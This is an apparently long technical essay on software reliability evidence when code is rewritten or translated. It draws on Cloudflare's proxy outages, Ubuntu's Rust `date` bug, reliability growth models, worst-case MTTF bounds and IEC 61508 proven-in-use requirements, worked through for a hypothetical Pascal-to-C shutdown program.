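FL did less damage that day, so during the outage Cloudflare's engineers moved two of the company's own services back to an earlier version of the proxy. But a false score can be harder to notice than an error page, and any system that relies on the scores will act on it. If FL had scored every request as human, customers' sites would have stayed open to both human visitors and every bot. Neither response is safe for all customers, because the harm depends on what each customer does with the score.

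Whether a program should stop after an error also depends on the system it controls. The Ariane inquiry recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates, because the rocket could not recover its orientation after a processor shutdown. A chemical reactor, by contrast, may be safest if the program stops with the feed valve closed. When something goes wrong, a reimplementation has to match its predecessor's behaviour or improve on it for the system in which it will run.

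FL2's months of live traffic gave no evidence of how it would handle an oversized file, because the file had always been the same size. Shadow running, in which engineers compare a replacement's outputs with its predecessor's on live inputs, would also have missed the difference until a bad file arrived. Each new feature file also created a new version of the proxy, just as a new table of trip limits creates a new version of a shutdown program. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released new programs in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. It also says that the proxy should have responded to the bad file by falling back on validated default settings and, if the bot module still failed, by letting traffic through with an acceptable classification.

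Seventeen days later, only the old proxy, FL, failed. Engineers used an emergency switch to disable a rule that triggered a further set of rules. They had used the switch before, but never on a rule of this type. FL tried to read a result that did not exist and returned errors for around 25 minutes, affecting customers who account for about 28% of the network's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) writes that the mistake had been in the code "undetected for many years". FL2, the Rust version, didn't have the mistake, and Cloudflare credits the kind of type checking that Rust performs. Years of traffic had not exposed this fault in FL, just as months of traffic had not exposed the limit in FL2.

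### Ubuntu: an option that did nothing

Ubuntu 25.10, a version of the Linux operating system released in October 2025, replaced many of its basic command-line tools. People had relied on the old tools, written in C by the GNU project, for decades. The new ones come from uutils, a project that is rewriting the GNU tools in Rust. Two weeks after the release, a developer at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, confirmed that one of the new tools had stopped automatic update checks on some machines. The fault affected desktop, server and cloud installations as well as container images, according to *Enabling updates on Ubuntu 25.10 systems* (Klode, 2025).

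The tool was `date`, which prints the date and time. Given the option `-r` and a file name, it should print when someone last modified that file, but the Rust version printed the current time. Rainer-Harbach (2025) explains in *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug* how this disabled the updates. Ubuntu's daily update script checks the age of a timestamp file to see whether enough time has passed since the last upgrade. With the faulty `date`, the file always appeared brand new, so the upgrade never ran. Canonical had already repaired `date`, but the affected machines could not fetch the repair automatically, so their users had to install it by hand.

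The fault put backups at risk as well as updates. A script might skip a backup because the last one looked recent, as Klode (2025) points out in *rust coreutils "date -r file" returns a wrong date*. The person who first reported the fault noticed it because monitoring scripts warned about files that nobody had touched.

In LWN's *Comments on "Date bug affects Ubuntu 25.10 automatic updates"* (2025), a reader traces the bug to an unfinished feature: the command accepted the `-r` option but ignored it. The uutils developers had fixed this in mid-September, too late for the version Ubuntu had chosen. The reader argues that people would have found the problem much sooner if the command had rejected the option with an error. That is plausible, since a script that stops with an error is easier to notice than one that always finds nothing to do.

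The uutils developers measure their tools against GNU's own tests, and they knew that some tests still failed. Passing them all would probably not have revealed this fault, because GNU evidently added its test for the option only after the fault came to light. That test, which appears in Debian's *reference.sh*, uses sample times from 23 October 2025, the day of Canonical's announcement. The original program had handled the option correctly for years without a test, so the test suite did not fully describe what the program did.

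The missing behaviour was documented, however. *Options for date*, in GNU's manual, lists the option under its long name, `--reference`. A developer who wrote a test for each option in the manual would have found the fault.

The manual would have been less help with another problem described in the LWN comments. Some software disabled unwanted scripts by replacing them with links to `true`, a command that does nothing and reports success. The Rust tools share a single program file, which selects the tool to run by the name of the command. When a script's name led to that file, the program had no tool with that name and failed. The links had depended on `true` working under any name, and users can rely on behaviour like that for years without anybody thinking to specify it.

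One commenter blamed the decision to rewrite the tools from scratch instead of translating the C code. A translation would have required uutils to use GNU's more restrictive licence. It would probably have carried over the working `-r` code, though translating can also introduce new faults. Another commenter said that people have adapted to whatever bugs remain in old software. A rewrite can therefore cause trouble even by correcting a mistake.

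Canonical had released the new tools in 25.10 to get as much real-world testing as possible before the next long-term version, 26.04. It also hired the security firm Zellic to examine them. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic found 113 issues between December 2025 and March 2026, and that the developers have resolved the vast majority. Funk's *uutils coreutils CVEs* (2026) notes that 44 of them received entries in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

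Ubuntu 26.04 kept the GNU versions of the commands that copy, move and delete files because the Rust versions had timing flaws that let an attacker change a file after a command checked it but before the command acted on it. The audit found many problems that several months of public use had not revealed. It does not show that the Rust tools have more flaws than the GNU tools, since a fair comparison would need an equally thorough audit of both.

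### Which link broke

| Case | What stayed the same | What differed | What the case isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The alignment code | How fast horizontal velocity built up | Inputs |
| Therac-25 | A software error shared with the Therac-20 | The hardware interlocks | Surrounding safeguards |
| Cloudflare | The oversized file | The response to it | Failure behaviour |
| Ubuntu | The commands that scripts used | Behaviour that the tests did not cover | Untested behaviour, including some that was undocumented |

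The Therac-25 comparison is the hardest to interpret, because AECL changed much of the machine besides removing the hardware interlocks. Only the software error that the Therac-25 shared with the Therac-20 allows a direct comparison with and without the interlocks.

The chemicals company's plan to rewrite its shutdown program in C raises little concern about inputs or safeguards, because neither would change. The relief valves also could not have hidden a fault as the Therac-20's interlocks did, since engineers would have seen that a valve had opened. Failure behaviour is a more serious concern, because a Pascal compiler can add checks that stop a program when a number goes out of range, whereas a C program will often carry on with a wrong value. If none of the 4,600 demands involved an out-of-range number, the record contains no evidence about how either program would handle one.

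## What do reliability growth models predict when code changes?

The arithmetic for a failure-free record assumes that the program doesn't change. In practice, engineers repair the faults that cause failures, and failures usually become rarer over the years. Reliability growth models describe this trend statistically. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that analysts use the times between successive failures to estimate the program's current reliability and project the trend forward. The estimate includes failures from every earlier version, so an owner can keep using old evidence after the code changes.

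### Two early models

In 1972, Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda published one of the first growth models. They assumed that a program starts with N faults, that each fault causes failures at the same rate φ, and that engineers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure. After i repairs, the program's failure rate is

φ × (N − i)

Each repair therefore lowers the failure rate by the same amount. A program with ten faults, each causing a failure once every five years on average, will fail about twice a year at first. After five repairs it will fail about once a year, and after ten it will not fail at all.

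Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto's model of 1979 gives the expected number of failures up to time t:

a × (1 − e^(−bt))

Here, a is the expected number of failures if the program runs forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve, a × b × e^(−bt), which falls by the same percentage every year. If a is 10 and b is 0.2 per year, the failure rate again starts at two a year and falls to about 0.74 a year after five years.

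In both models, repairs are immediate, always work and never add a fault. Both also need a fixed operational profile, because φ and b depend on how often the triggering inputs occur. Neither formula has a term for new code. After a rewrite, an analyst would have to choose a new value for N or a, and the old failure times contain no information about that value.

Littlewood adds that no single growth model is accurate for every program, and that nobody can tell in advance which one will suit a particular program. Analysts have to compare each model's past predictions with what happened next. Even a model that has predicted well may become inaccurate if the debugging process changes, such as when a new team takes over or the developers add functions. A rewrite replaces all the code and often brings in a new team.

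### Most faults rarely cause failures

The assumption that all faults cause failures at the same rate is badly wrong for at least some software. In 1984, Edward Adams analysed problem reports for nine IBM products and sorted the faults into eight classes by how long each would take, on average, to cause a failure. In his results, which Littlewood reproduces, 34% of the faults in one typical product were in the class that causes failures least often, about once per fault in 5,000 years of use. Only 0.7% were in the class that causes them most often, about once per fault in 19 months.

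By these figures, the two classes of faults with the most frequent failures held about 2% of the product's faults but caused about two-thirds of its failures. The rarest third of the faults caused less than 1% of the failures. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, removing 2% of the faults would lower the failure rate by only 2%.

Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the first repairs improve reliability most. Littlewood gives an example from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of execution, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. By the 130th failure, the system had run for almost 12 times as long, but the estimate was less than four times as high.

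A program can therefore become quite reliable while most of its faults remain. If the Pascal shutdown program had a fault that caused a failure once in 5,000 demands, that fault would have about a 40% chance of causing no failures in the 4,600 demands on record.

### A worst-case bound

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, found a way to limit the failure rate without knowing how frequent each fault is. Suppose a program has run for a time t, and engineers removed each fault as soon as it caused a failure. A fault with rate λ has a probability e^(−λt) of staying hidden for that long. If it is still there, it will cause failures at rate λ, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is

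λ × e^(−λt)

A fault contributes little to the failure rate if it is very frequent, because engineers have almost certainly removed it, or very rare, because it hardly ever causes a failure. After ten years, a fault that would cause one failure a year if left unfixed contributes an average of 0.00005 failures a year, and one that would cause a failure once in a thousand years contributes 0.001.

The worst fault is somewhere in between. The derivative of the expression with respect to λ is e^(−λt) × (1 − λt), which is zero when λ equals 1/t. Substituting that value gives the largest possible contribution:

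1 / (e × t)

After ten years, the worst fault is one that strikes once in ten years, and it contributes 0.037 failures a year. If the program started with N faults, together they contribute at most N / (e × t). Turning this upside down gives a lower limit on the mean time to failure, or MTTF:

MTTF ≥ e × t / N

This result still requires perfect repairs and a stable operational profile. Removing one fault must not change how often the others cause failures, and the failure rates of separate faults must add up. The analyst also has to estimate N. If the true N is twice the estimate, the guaranteed time is half as long.

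Engineers may need to see several failures before they can repair a fault. If they need d failures on average, Bishop and Bloomfield replace t with t/d, which gives

MTTF ≥ e × t / (N × d)

Poor reporting makes d larger. If engineers repair faults only after five failures on average, the guaranteed time is a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

Bishop and colleagues apply the same formula to upgrades. Suppose an upgrade adds ΔN new faults and has been in use for a time Δt. The new faults have had little time to reveal themselves, so they dominate the worst case, and the guaranteed MTTF is less than

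e × Δt / (ΔN × d)

It is less than this figure because the old faults still contribute. In a rewrite that keeps none of the old code, every fault counts as new, and the formula gives the whole guarantee.

### Ten years of use against five weeks

If an old program started with ten faults and has run for ten years, its guaranteed MTTF is 2.7 years. If its rewrite started with only five faults but has run for 0.1 years (about five weeks), the rewrite's guaranteed MTTF is about 20 days. Both figures assume that engineers repair every fault at its first failure (d = 1). The rewrite would need five years of use to reach the old program's guarantee.

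These figures are worst-case bounds, not the expected reliability of either program. They assume that every fault has the worst possible rate for the moment of the calculation, which is once in ten years for the old program and ten times a year for the rewrite. The last column of the table instead uses the mix of frequent and rare faults from the IBM product described above.

| Program | Initial faults | Time in use | Guaranteed MTTF | MTTF with IBM's mix of faults |
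|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10 | 10 years | 2.7 years | 33 years |
| Rewrite | 5 | 0.1 years | 20 days | 20 years |

The guarantees differ by a factor of 50, but with IBM's mix of faults, the rewrite fails less than twice as often as the old program. The bound does not mean that customers should expect a failure within three weeks. However, five weeks of use is too short to show that the rewrite has IBM's mix of faults. A single fault that causes an average of ten failures a year would have a 37% chance of causing none in that time.

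Assuming how failure rates vary across faults can bring the guaranteed reliability closer to the expected reliability. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield obtain a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the logarithms of the faults' failure rates follow a bell curve. They argue that a program's structure produces roughly this distribution.

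Even the guarantee limits only the average probability of failure on demand (pfd). *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) shows that the bound applies to demands as well as to time. Suppose translating the shutdown program into C adds one fault, and the C version then handles a year's 460 demands. The average pfd from that fault is at most 0.0008, just inside the SIL 3 limit. In the worst case, that average combines a 63% chance that engineers have found and removed the fault with a 37% chance that the program still has a pfd of 0.0022, which is outside the limit.

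Relying on reliability growth for a shutdown program also has a practical drawback. Engineers find the fault when the program fails to close a valve on a real reactor, leaving only the relief valve to prevent an accident. Letting customers find the remaining faults may be acceptable for a word processor.

Frequent upgrades can make the guarantee worse over time. Suppose each annual release adds five faults, and engineers repair each fault at its first failure. The guaranteed MTTF falls from about 200 days just before the second release to 68 days just before the eleventh, because faults from ten releases then contribute. Bishop and colleagues conclude that a product that constantly gains new functions does not become more reliable overall and may become less reliable in the long run.

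### When the inputs change

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, report that the bound appears to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental results. Bishop plots it against the field record of a commercial teleswitch (a remotely operated switch), whose reliability generally improved with use but dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years. He suggests that the teleswitch may have moved from field trials to full operation at that point, which changed its inputs. The original bound no longer applies after such a change.

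Bishop proposes a way to adjust the worst-case failure rate when a program's inputs change. He assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its part of the program runs. In one example, a program has a ten-line common section and two ten-line branches. During testing, 99% of runs take the first branch and 1% take the second. If a new user's inputs split evenly between the branches, the second branch runs 50 times as often as it did in testing, and the worst-case failure rate for the whole program becomes 17 times as high.

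This method would have missed the Ariane 5 failure. The alignment code ran on both rockets, but the size of the numbers it processed changed. Bishop acknowledges that a fault's failure rate can change even if its part of the program runs equally often, but he has to assume that it doesn't. The method is useful for finding code that the old users rarely ran, but it cannot show that frequently used code will handle new values correctly.

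### How often repairs need repairing

Both the growth models and the basic bound assume that repairs work. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) collects several estimates of how often they don't. Yin and colleagues found that 15% to 24% of sampled fixes to large operating systems were incorrect. Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of security fixes in open-source projects were incomplete and about 5% caused new problems. Capers Jones estimates that about 7% of repairs across the industry introduce a new defect. These studies define a bad repair differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

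Beale's own data come from the Linux kernel, where developers usually record which earlier change a fix corrects. He found that fixes from 2018 to 2023 needed an average of 7.6 further fixes per hundred within two years, with no sign of improvement over the period. Some of these further fixes completed an unfinished repair instead of correcting a new fault. The count also misses any fix whose author did not record which change it corrected.

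Larger fixes needed further fixing more often. Fixes of one or two lines needed 2.3 further fixes per hundred within two years, those of 21 to 40 lines needed 14, and those of 161 to 320 lines needed 57. Doubling the size of a fix multiplies the number of further fixes by about 1.6. Beale warns against extending this pattern beyond a few hundred lines, so it can't be used to predict the faults in a complete rewrite.

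The data show why a small repair is different from a rewrite. Fixes of three to five lines needed 3.6 further fixes per hundred, so each adds roughly 0.036 faults. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the bound also works when the expected number of faults is below one. If engineers made such a repair to the ten-year-old program in the example, its guaranteed MTTF would be 2.7 years just before the repair, about 2.0 years five weeks after it, and 2.9 years a full year after it.

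For a safety function, though, the time just after the repair also matters. Littlewood, like Schäbe and Braband, would restart the count of failure-free use at zero. Judging by the kernel data, this is usually too pessimistic for a repair of a few lines. But an owner who needs 99% confidence cannot ignore a 2–4% risk that the repair itself was faulty.

### Does old code become safer?

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that code becomes safer with age. It reports that memory safety vulnerabilities, which arise when a program reads or writes the wrong part of its memory, decay exponentially, and that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer of them per line than new code. Google therefore recommends leaving most old code in place and using safer languages for new code, since rewriting code helps less the older it is.

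The two figures are calculated from the average lifetime of known vulnerabilities. An average of 2.5 years gives the factor of 7.4, and an average of about four years gives 3.4. Google's curve has the same shape as Goel and Okumoto's and depends on the same assumption, that every fault has an equal chance of being found in a given year. Adams's data are a reason to doubt that assumption.

The kernel does not follow an exponential curve either. The table shows the number of further fixes per year that Beale found for every 1,000 earlier fixes, by the age of the earlier fix.

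| Age of the earlier fix | 2025 | May to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 275 | 133 |
| 30 to 180 days | 69 | 72 |
| 180 days to 1 year | 23 | 52 |
| 1 to 3 years | 9.7 | 31 |
| 3 to 5 years | 4.8 | 11 |
| 5 to 11 years | 2.0 | 6.9 |

In 2025, the kernel's rate for code between one and three years old was about 1/28 of the rate for code under a month old. Exponential decay with an average lifetime of 2.5 years would only have halved it. The later decline was slower than exponential. Google counts memory vulnerabilities, while Beale counts all recorded fixes to earlier fixes, so their results could differ for other reasons. But the kernel's rates fall roughly in proportion to 1/t, like Bishop and Bloomfield's bound. If this pattern holds, a replacement is at its greatest disadvantage in its first few months.

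Older studies also disagree about how much software improves with age. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study by Ozment and Schechter in which reports of vulnerabilities in the original code of the OpenBSD operating system became less frequent over 7.5 years. Rescorla modelled vulnerability discoveries in two web servers as roughly linear over time and concluded that finding and fixing them may not improve security much.

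The kernel's rates for each age of code barely changed between 2019 and 2025. In 2026, as AI tools for finding bugs came into wide use, the rates for code more than six months old rose two- to fourfold. The earlier low rates for old code had partly reflected how hard people had searched for bugs. One of the AI tools discovered a fault that had been in the kernel since 2011 and let an ordinary user take full control of a machine (Whittaker 2026, *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*). In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated run that found and validated 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel.

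These discoveries do not mean that the kernel had been failing more often than its users thought, because finding a fault does not change how often ordinary inputs trigger it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) also points out that an old bug may be in code that nobody can reach, and that its age is weak evidence of its severity. A shutdown program that responds only to reactor pressure can keep a low pfd despite many undiscovered faults if ordinary inputs rarely trigger them. Attackers choose their inputs, however, so the rarity of failures in normal use offers little protection to software they can reach.

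The choice of language can also outweigh the age of the code. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) estimates that Google's Android system has had about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure rests on one vulnerability in five million lines, which Google caught before release. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, a Rust rewrite would start with far fewer memory vulnerabilities. It could still contain logic errors like the one in Ubuntu's `date` command. The chemicals company is moving from Pascal to C, so it can't expect this benefit.

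### Which changes start a new curve

After a small repair, reliability continues along the old growth curve, with a temporary setback, as long as the inputs stay the same. It also stays on that curve after refactoring that leaves the compiled program identical. If refactoring changes the compiled program, the altered parts start a new curve, while untouched parts keep their history unless the new code interferes with them. Adding functions has the same effect.

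A complete rewrite starts a new reliability growth curve because none of its code has been used before. Publishing the existing code can also start a new curve, even if the code is unchanged, when adopters supply different inputs. The old history may still give some reason for confidence, but Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, find that even excellent experience with earlier products or environments adds only modestly to confidence in a new one.

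Translation falls between a repair and a rewrite. The Pascal program has never failed, so engineers have never repaired it, and any faults it started with are still there. Programmers who translate it routine by routine will probably copy many of those faults. If the same inputs trigger a copied fault in both languages, the 4,600 demands remain evidence that the fault rarely causes a failure. They are not evidence about mistakes the programmers make in translation.

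The company can reduce that uncertainty by running the C program for longer or by finding translation mistakes before the program goes into service. If the company expects one such mistake, the program needs about 3,700 demands, or eight years of use across the 460 reactors, before the bound on the average pfd from translation mistakes falls to one in 10,000. If careful checking lowers the expected number of mistakes to 0.1, the program needs about 370 demands, or ten months of use.

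## What does IEC 61508 require before past use counts as evidence?

Industrial safety systems usually have to meet a standard, so the chemicals company's assessor will want more than a calculation. In the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, clause 7.4.2.12 of Part 3, which covers software, gives an owner three ways to qualify software that existed before a project began. Route 1S is for software whose developers followed IEC 61508 from the start. Route 2S is for software that is proven in use, meaning that its past operation is sufficient evidence that it is fit for a safety function. Route 3S is for software whose developers followed some other process, which an assessor then examines.

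The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, an industry guide for assessors, allows owners to combine the routes. An owner could use Route 2S for an early release with a long history and a good defect record, Route 3S for the changes between that release and the present one, and Route 1S for all later work. The early release's record then keeps some value after a change, because only the changes need separate approval. Combining routes helps less with a complete rewrite, which has none of the early release's code.

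Under the guide, an owner using Route 2S needs version records for the whole period of use and an auditable count of the copies in use. Bulk sales of untraceable licences don't count, because nobody can show that customers ever ran the software. The owner also needs a database of reported faults, an estimate of how many went unreported, and figures showing that the fault density is falling. Finally, the owner must calculate a probability of failure, with a confidence level, and compare it with the target for the SIL.

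A falling fault density usually means that developers have been repairing the program, but the calculation for a failure-free record assumes that the program has not changed. The guide partly addresses this by requiring any owner who combines operating hours from several releases to justify doing so quantitatively.

These rules apply to the buyer as well as the seller. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) calls the requirements "very demanding" and says that the end user keeps overall responsibility for the safety system, even if a supplier does the assessment. So a vendor's claim that its product is proven in use is not enough for the user's safety case.

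### A hardware clause for software

Part 3 takes its conditions for Route 2S from clause 7.4.10 of Part 2. Part 2 covers complete systems, including their hardware, but excludes software. Under the 61508 Association's guide, assessors are to apply the clause by treating the program as if it were a hardware element.

Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* lists several of the conditions with their first-edition clause numbers. The claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis, and the owner must have collected failure data adequately. The assessor should also consider how complex and novel the component is and what would happen if it failed. These conditions also make sense for software, but the assessor must still decide which inputs the records must cover, in what order and with what timing.

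In April 2013, members of the international group responsible for Part 3 met in Frankfurt, and its chair asked the German members to write better conditions. Peter Ladkin, who took part, describes their work in a mailing-list post, *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013). Their proposal, about three pages long, drew on four years of advice from the statistician Bev Littlewood. Its purpose was to ensure that the future use would have the same relevant statistical properties as the recorded use.

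Ladkin had first tried to model software as a finite-state machine, a device that moves predictably between a fixed set of states. He gave up partly because ambiguous programming languages and optimising compilers can make source code behave unpredictably. The same Pascal source might therefore behave differently if the compiler changed.

### The 2016 conditions

The IEC published its replacement for the Route 2S text as a technical specification, TS 61508-3-1 (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2016), which covers only claims for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The IEC issues technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when it cannot get enough support for a full standard. It intended this one to replace the Route 2S text in a future edition of Part 3, so the 2010 wording stayed in the standard in the meantime.

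The owner first needs a software description that meets the standard's rules for safety requirements and also covers the previous use. The owner must then document every combination of input data, order of execution and timing that the claim covers and that will occur in the new use. Input data include anything the hardware itself feeds to the program, such as diagnostic signals. Combinations outside the claim must meet separate requirements.

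The combinations must also have occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency as they will in the new one. The owner has to justify the forecast of these frequencies by comparing it with the old records. There must be evidence that the documentation is complete, and the hardware and demand profiles must be identical. For hardware, this includes the processor, memory, clock and the behaviour of the bus, which carries data between components.

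Finally, the owner has to analyse and test the software together with the hardware it will run on. Each test needs a stated goal and an estimate of how much confidence the test gives that the goal was met. A good field record reduces the need for other evidence but does not replace testing.

A program that reads a pressure sensor cannot literally meet the condition on inputs, because two demands will almost never produce exactly the same series of readings. The specification's notes say that proven in use can be hard to show for analogue data and suggest dividing the inputs mathematically into groups. The chemicals company could group its demands by starting pressure and by how fast the pressure rose, then compare how often each group occurs.

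Grouping makes the condition workable, but engineers have to choose the right groups. An engineer who grouped rocket flights by time since lift-off would have put the first 40 seconds of Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 flights together and missed the difference in horizontal velocity that destroyed Ariane 5.

The notes also warn that a hidden internal state can make a program give different results for the same inputs in the same order and with the same timing. The specification therefore adds further restrictions. The shutdown program would be easier to justify than an operating system if it starts every demand from the same state.

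### Where the rewrite fails

The table compares the plan to run a C version on the existing 460 reactors with a hypothetical case in which the company builds another reactor of the same design and installs the unchanged Pascal program on it.

| Condition | Pascal program on a new, identical reactor | C program on the existing reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the software and its previous use | Available, if the specification meets the standard's rules | No previous use to describe |
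| Documented inputs, order of execution and timing | Sensor readings for 4,600 demands | The same readings, but no record of how the C program would have processed them |
| Same relative frequencies | Likely, if the company runs the new reactor in the same way | Likely, because the reactors are the same |
| Complete records | Yes: engineers checked every demand | Complete, but for a different program |
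| Identical hardware and demand profiles | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis of operating experience with software and hardware together | Ten years of experience | No experience |

The C program meets the conditions about its operating environment but not those about its own record of use. More data from the Pascal program would not help, because the missing evidence is about how the C code behaves when it runs. Its timing is also unknown, since a different compiler may produce faster or slower code for the same task.

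One of the specification's notes defines a reused function by the requirements it fulfils, not by a construct in a programming language. This does not let the company count the function's history in Pascal as evidence for the C program, even if closing the feed valve when the pressure passes a limit is the same function in both languages. The specification covers pre-existing software elements, and its conditions concern how that software has executed and what experience exists of it running on its hardware. The function's ten years of history cannot meet those conditions for the C program, because that program does not yet exist.

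The company would therefore have to develop the C program as new software under the ordinary rules of Part 3. The 61508 Association's guide is more lenient about inputs than the 2016 specification, since it requires only a "similar" operational profile. That makes no difference here, because the reactors and their demands would stay the same.

The Pascal program's 4,600 clean demands are just enough to support SIL 3 at 99% confidence, but the 2016 specification would limit the company's claim to SIL 2. SIL 2 needs only 460 clean demands at the same confidence, so the last nine years of the record would not raise the SIL the company could claim.

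### The dispute over Annex D

Annex D of Part 7 gives statistical guidance, which Ladkin and Littlewood quote as "initial guidelines" for judging existing software by its operational experience. It includes a table of the demands or hours an owner needs for each SIL, based on the same sample-size arithmetic as for any failure-free record.

A table like this is easy to misuse. In another mailing-list post, *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model* (2015), Ladkin reports hearing of developers who put their figures into the table and then asked assessors to approve the software because the numbers were high enough. Some of that software had been through many versions. He calls the annex "awful" because it doesn't stress even the basic assumptions, and suggests it should say "DOESN'T WORK" in big red letters. His evidence is anecdotal, so it doesn't show how common the practice is or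 how often assessors accept it.

Ladkin also thinks the annex recommends the method for the wrong kind of software. The annex calls the method "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, library modules, compilers and other system software. When Michael Pont quoted this passage in the discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), Ladkin replied that it showed clearly why the annex needed revising. He and Littlewood find it nearly impossible to show that an operating system's past and future inputs match.

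*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) also argues that software failures can depend on what has already happened, whereas in a Poisson process the chance of failure in the next few microseconds is the same at every moment. An operating system that is microseconds away from an unavoidable crash will certainly fail, while one that has just started almost never does. The crash example is unconvincing, because an observer who cannot see the crash coming would still give it the average probability. The start-up example is sound, but an assessor could leave the moments after start-up out of the count. Ladkin expects that people could get around such a simple counterexample, and he relies more on the problem of matching inputs.

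He also points out that IEC 61508 sets no numerical failure target for software. Its figures apply to random failures of whole safety functions, and it treats software failures as systematic, meaning they are caused by design mistakes. Software can therefore reach the number in the table without meeting the standard, even if every statistical assumption holds.

Schäbe and Braband, who published a more permissive argument for the Poisson model in the same year, want standards committees to make things as easy as possible for engineers. They would keep the requirements to a minimum and rely on assessors to check that owners meet them. This could work if the assessors know the statistics, but it would do little to stop the misuse Ladkin describes, in which developers treat the table as the whole requirement.

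Daniels and Tudor (2022) argued against evaluating software statistically at all. They noted that the aviation software standard DO-178C rejects these techniques while IEC 61508-3 accepts them, and they were concerned about industry pressure to approve commercial and open-source software on the basis of its service history. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor's examples do not meet the conditions for a Bernoulli process. If he is right, the examples are evidence that people misapply the method, which was also his complaint about Annex D, rather than evidence that the method is wrong.

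### Rules for trains and cars

The European railway signalling standard EN 50129 also accepts past use as evidence. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, its 2003 edition recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment, according to Schäbe and Braband. It also recommends a safety analysis and detailed documentation of changes, even minor ones. The standard does not explain where these figures come from.

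A million hours is far too short to show statistically that a system meets SIL 3 or SIL 4. Without any failures, it rules out a rate above three per million hours at 95% confidence. SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours, so the record would have to be 30 times as long, or 300 times as long for SIL 4. The recommendation makes sense only as a supplement to other evidence. It also seems to allow minor changes during the two years without restarting the count.

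In the car industry, Part 8 of ISO 26262 allows a proven-in-use argument for a product that is identical to, or has much in common with, one already on the road. For ASIL D, the strictest of its four safety grades, it requires 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* notes that ISO 26262 gives little justification for its numbers. The 1.2 billion figure corresponds to a rate of one incident per billion hours at 70% confidence, since the natural logarithm of 1/0.3 is about 1.2. At 99% confidence, the standard would have to require almost four times as many hours.

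Carmakers can accumulate operating hours much faster than the owner of a chemical plant. If each car runs for 400 hours a year, a million cars will reach 1.2 billion hours in three years. Carmakers still have to learn about the incidents, which is difficult if drivers restart the car and never report the problem.

A separate document, ISO/PAS 8926, covers existing software that was not developed according to ISO 26262. Its subject is therefore closer to Route 3S than to Route 2S.

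### The third edition

The IEC has nearly finished a new edition of IEC 61508. Voting on the final draft of Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects the edition to be available in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new Part 3 moves the requirements of TS 61508-3-1 into its main text and no longer relies on a hardware clause. It also extends them to systematic capability levels SC 3 and SC 4. Systematic capability measures how well an element is protected against design faults, and each level corresponds to the SIL with the same number. An owner with enough evidence could therefore use a field record to support a SIL 3 function, which the 2016 specification did not allow. The Pascal program's full ten years could then be useful as evidence, but the C program would still have no history of its own.

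Annex D also has new wording, explanations and examples (IEC, 2026). Ladkin, who had a large part in the revision, wrote in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that he was "pretty happy" with the version in the committee draft. He added that almost everyone agrees the annex is not enough, but they disagree about what else to say. A German committee he set up in 2016 to work on the problem broke up.

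### Does a small change erase the evidence?

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, write that one might reasonably call these strict conditions "too Draconian". They accept that after even a small change to a system or its use, the old record is no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict. But they argue that it is still relevant evidence, because small changes rarely reduce reliability radically, though they can. It is hard to work out how much less the evidence is worth after a change. They find it most disturbing to ignore such evidence when a system has to be extremely reliable, because there is never enough evidence in those cases.

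Ladkin's reply would be that the arithmetic is valid only for identical distributions of inputs, as his maintenance-mode example shows.

A change in inputs, though, can raise the pfd by at most the share of demands that are unfamiliar. Even if the Pascal program failed on every unfamiliar demand, it would stay within SIL 2 as long as those demands made up less than 0.9% of the total. An owner who can reliably bound the difference in inputs therefore doesn't need identical frequencies to claim SIL 2.

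A change to the program is harder to limit in this way. An assessor can compare old and new inputs in logs, but a single altered line of code may change the result of every demand. Without examining the new code, the assessor has no mathematical reason to put the C program's pfd below 1, however reliable the Pascal program was.

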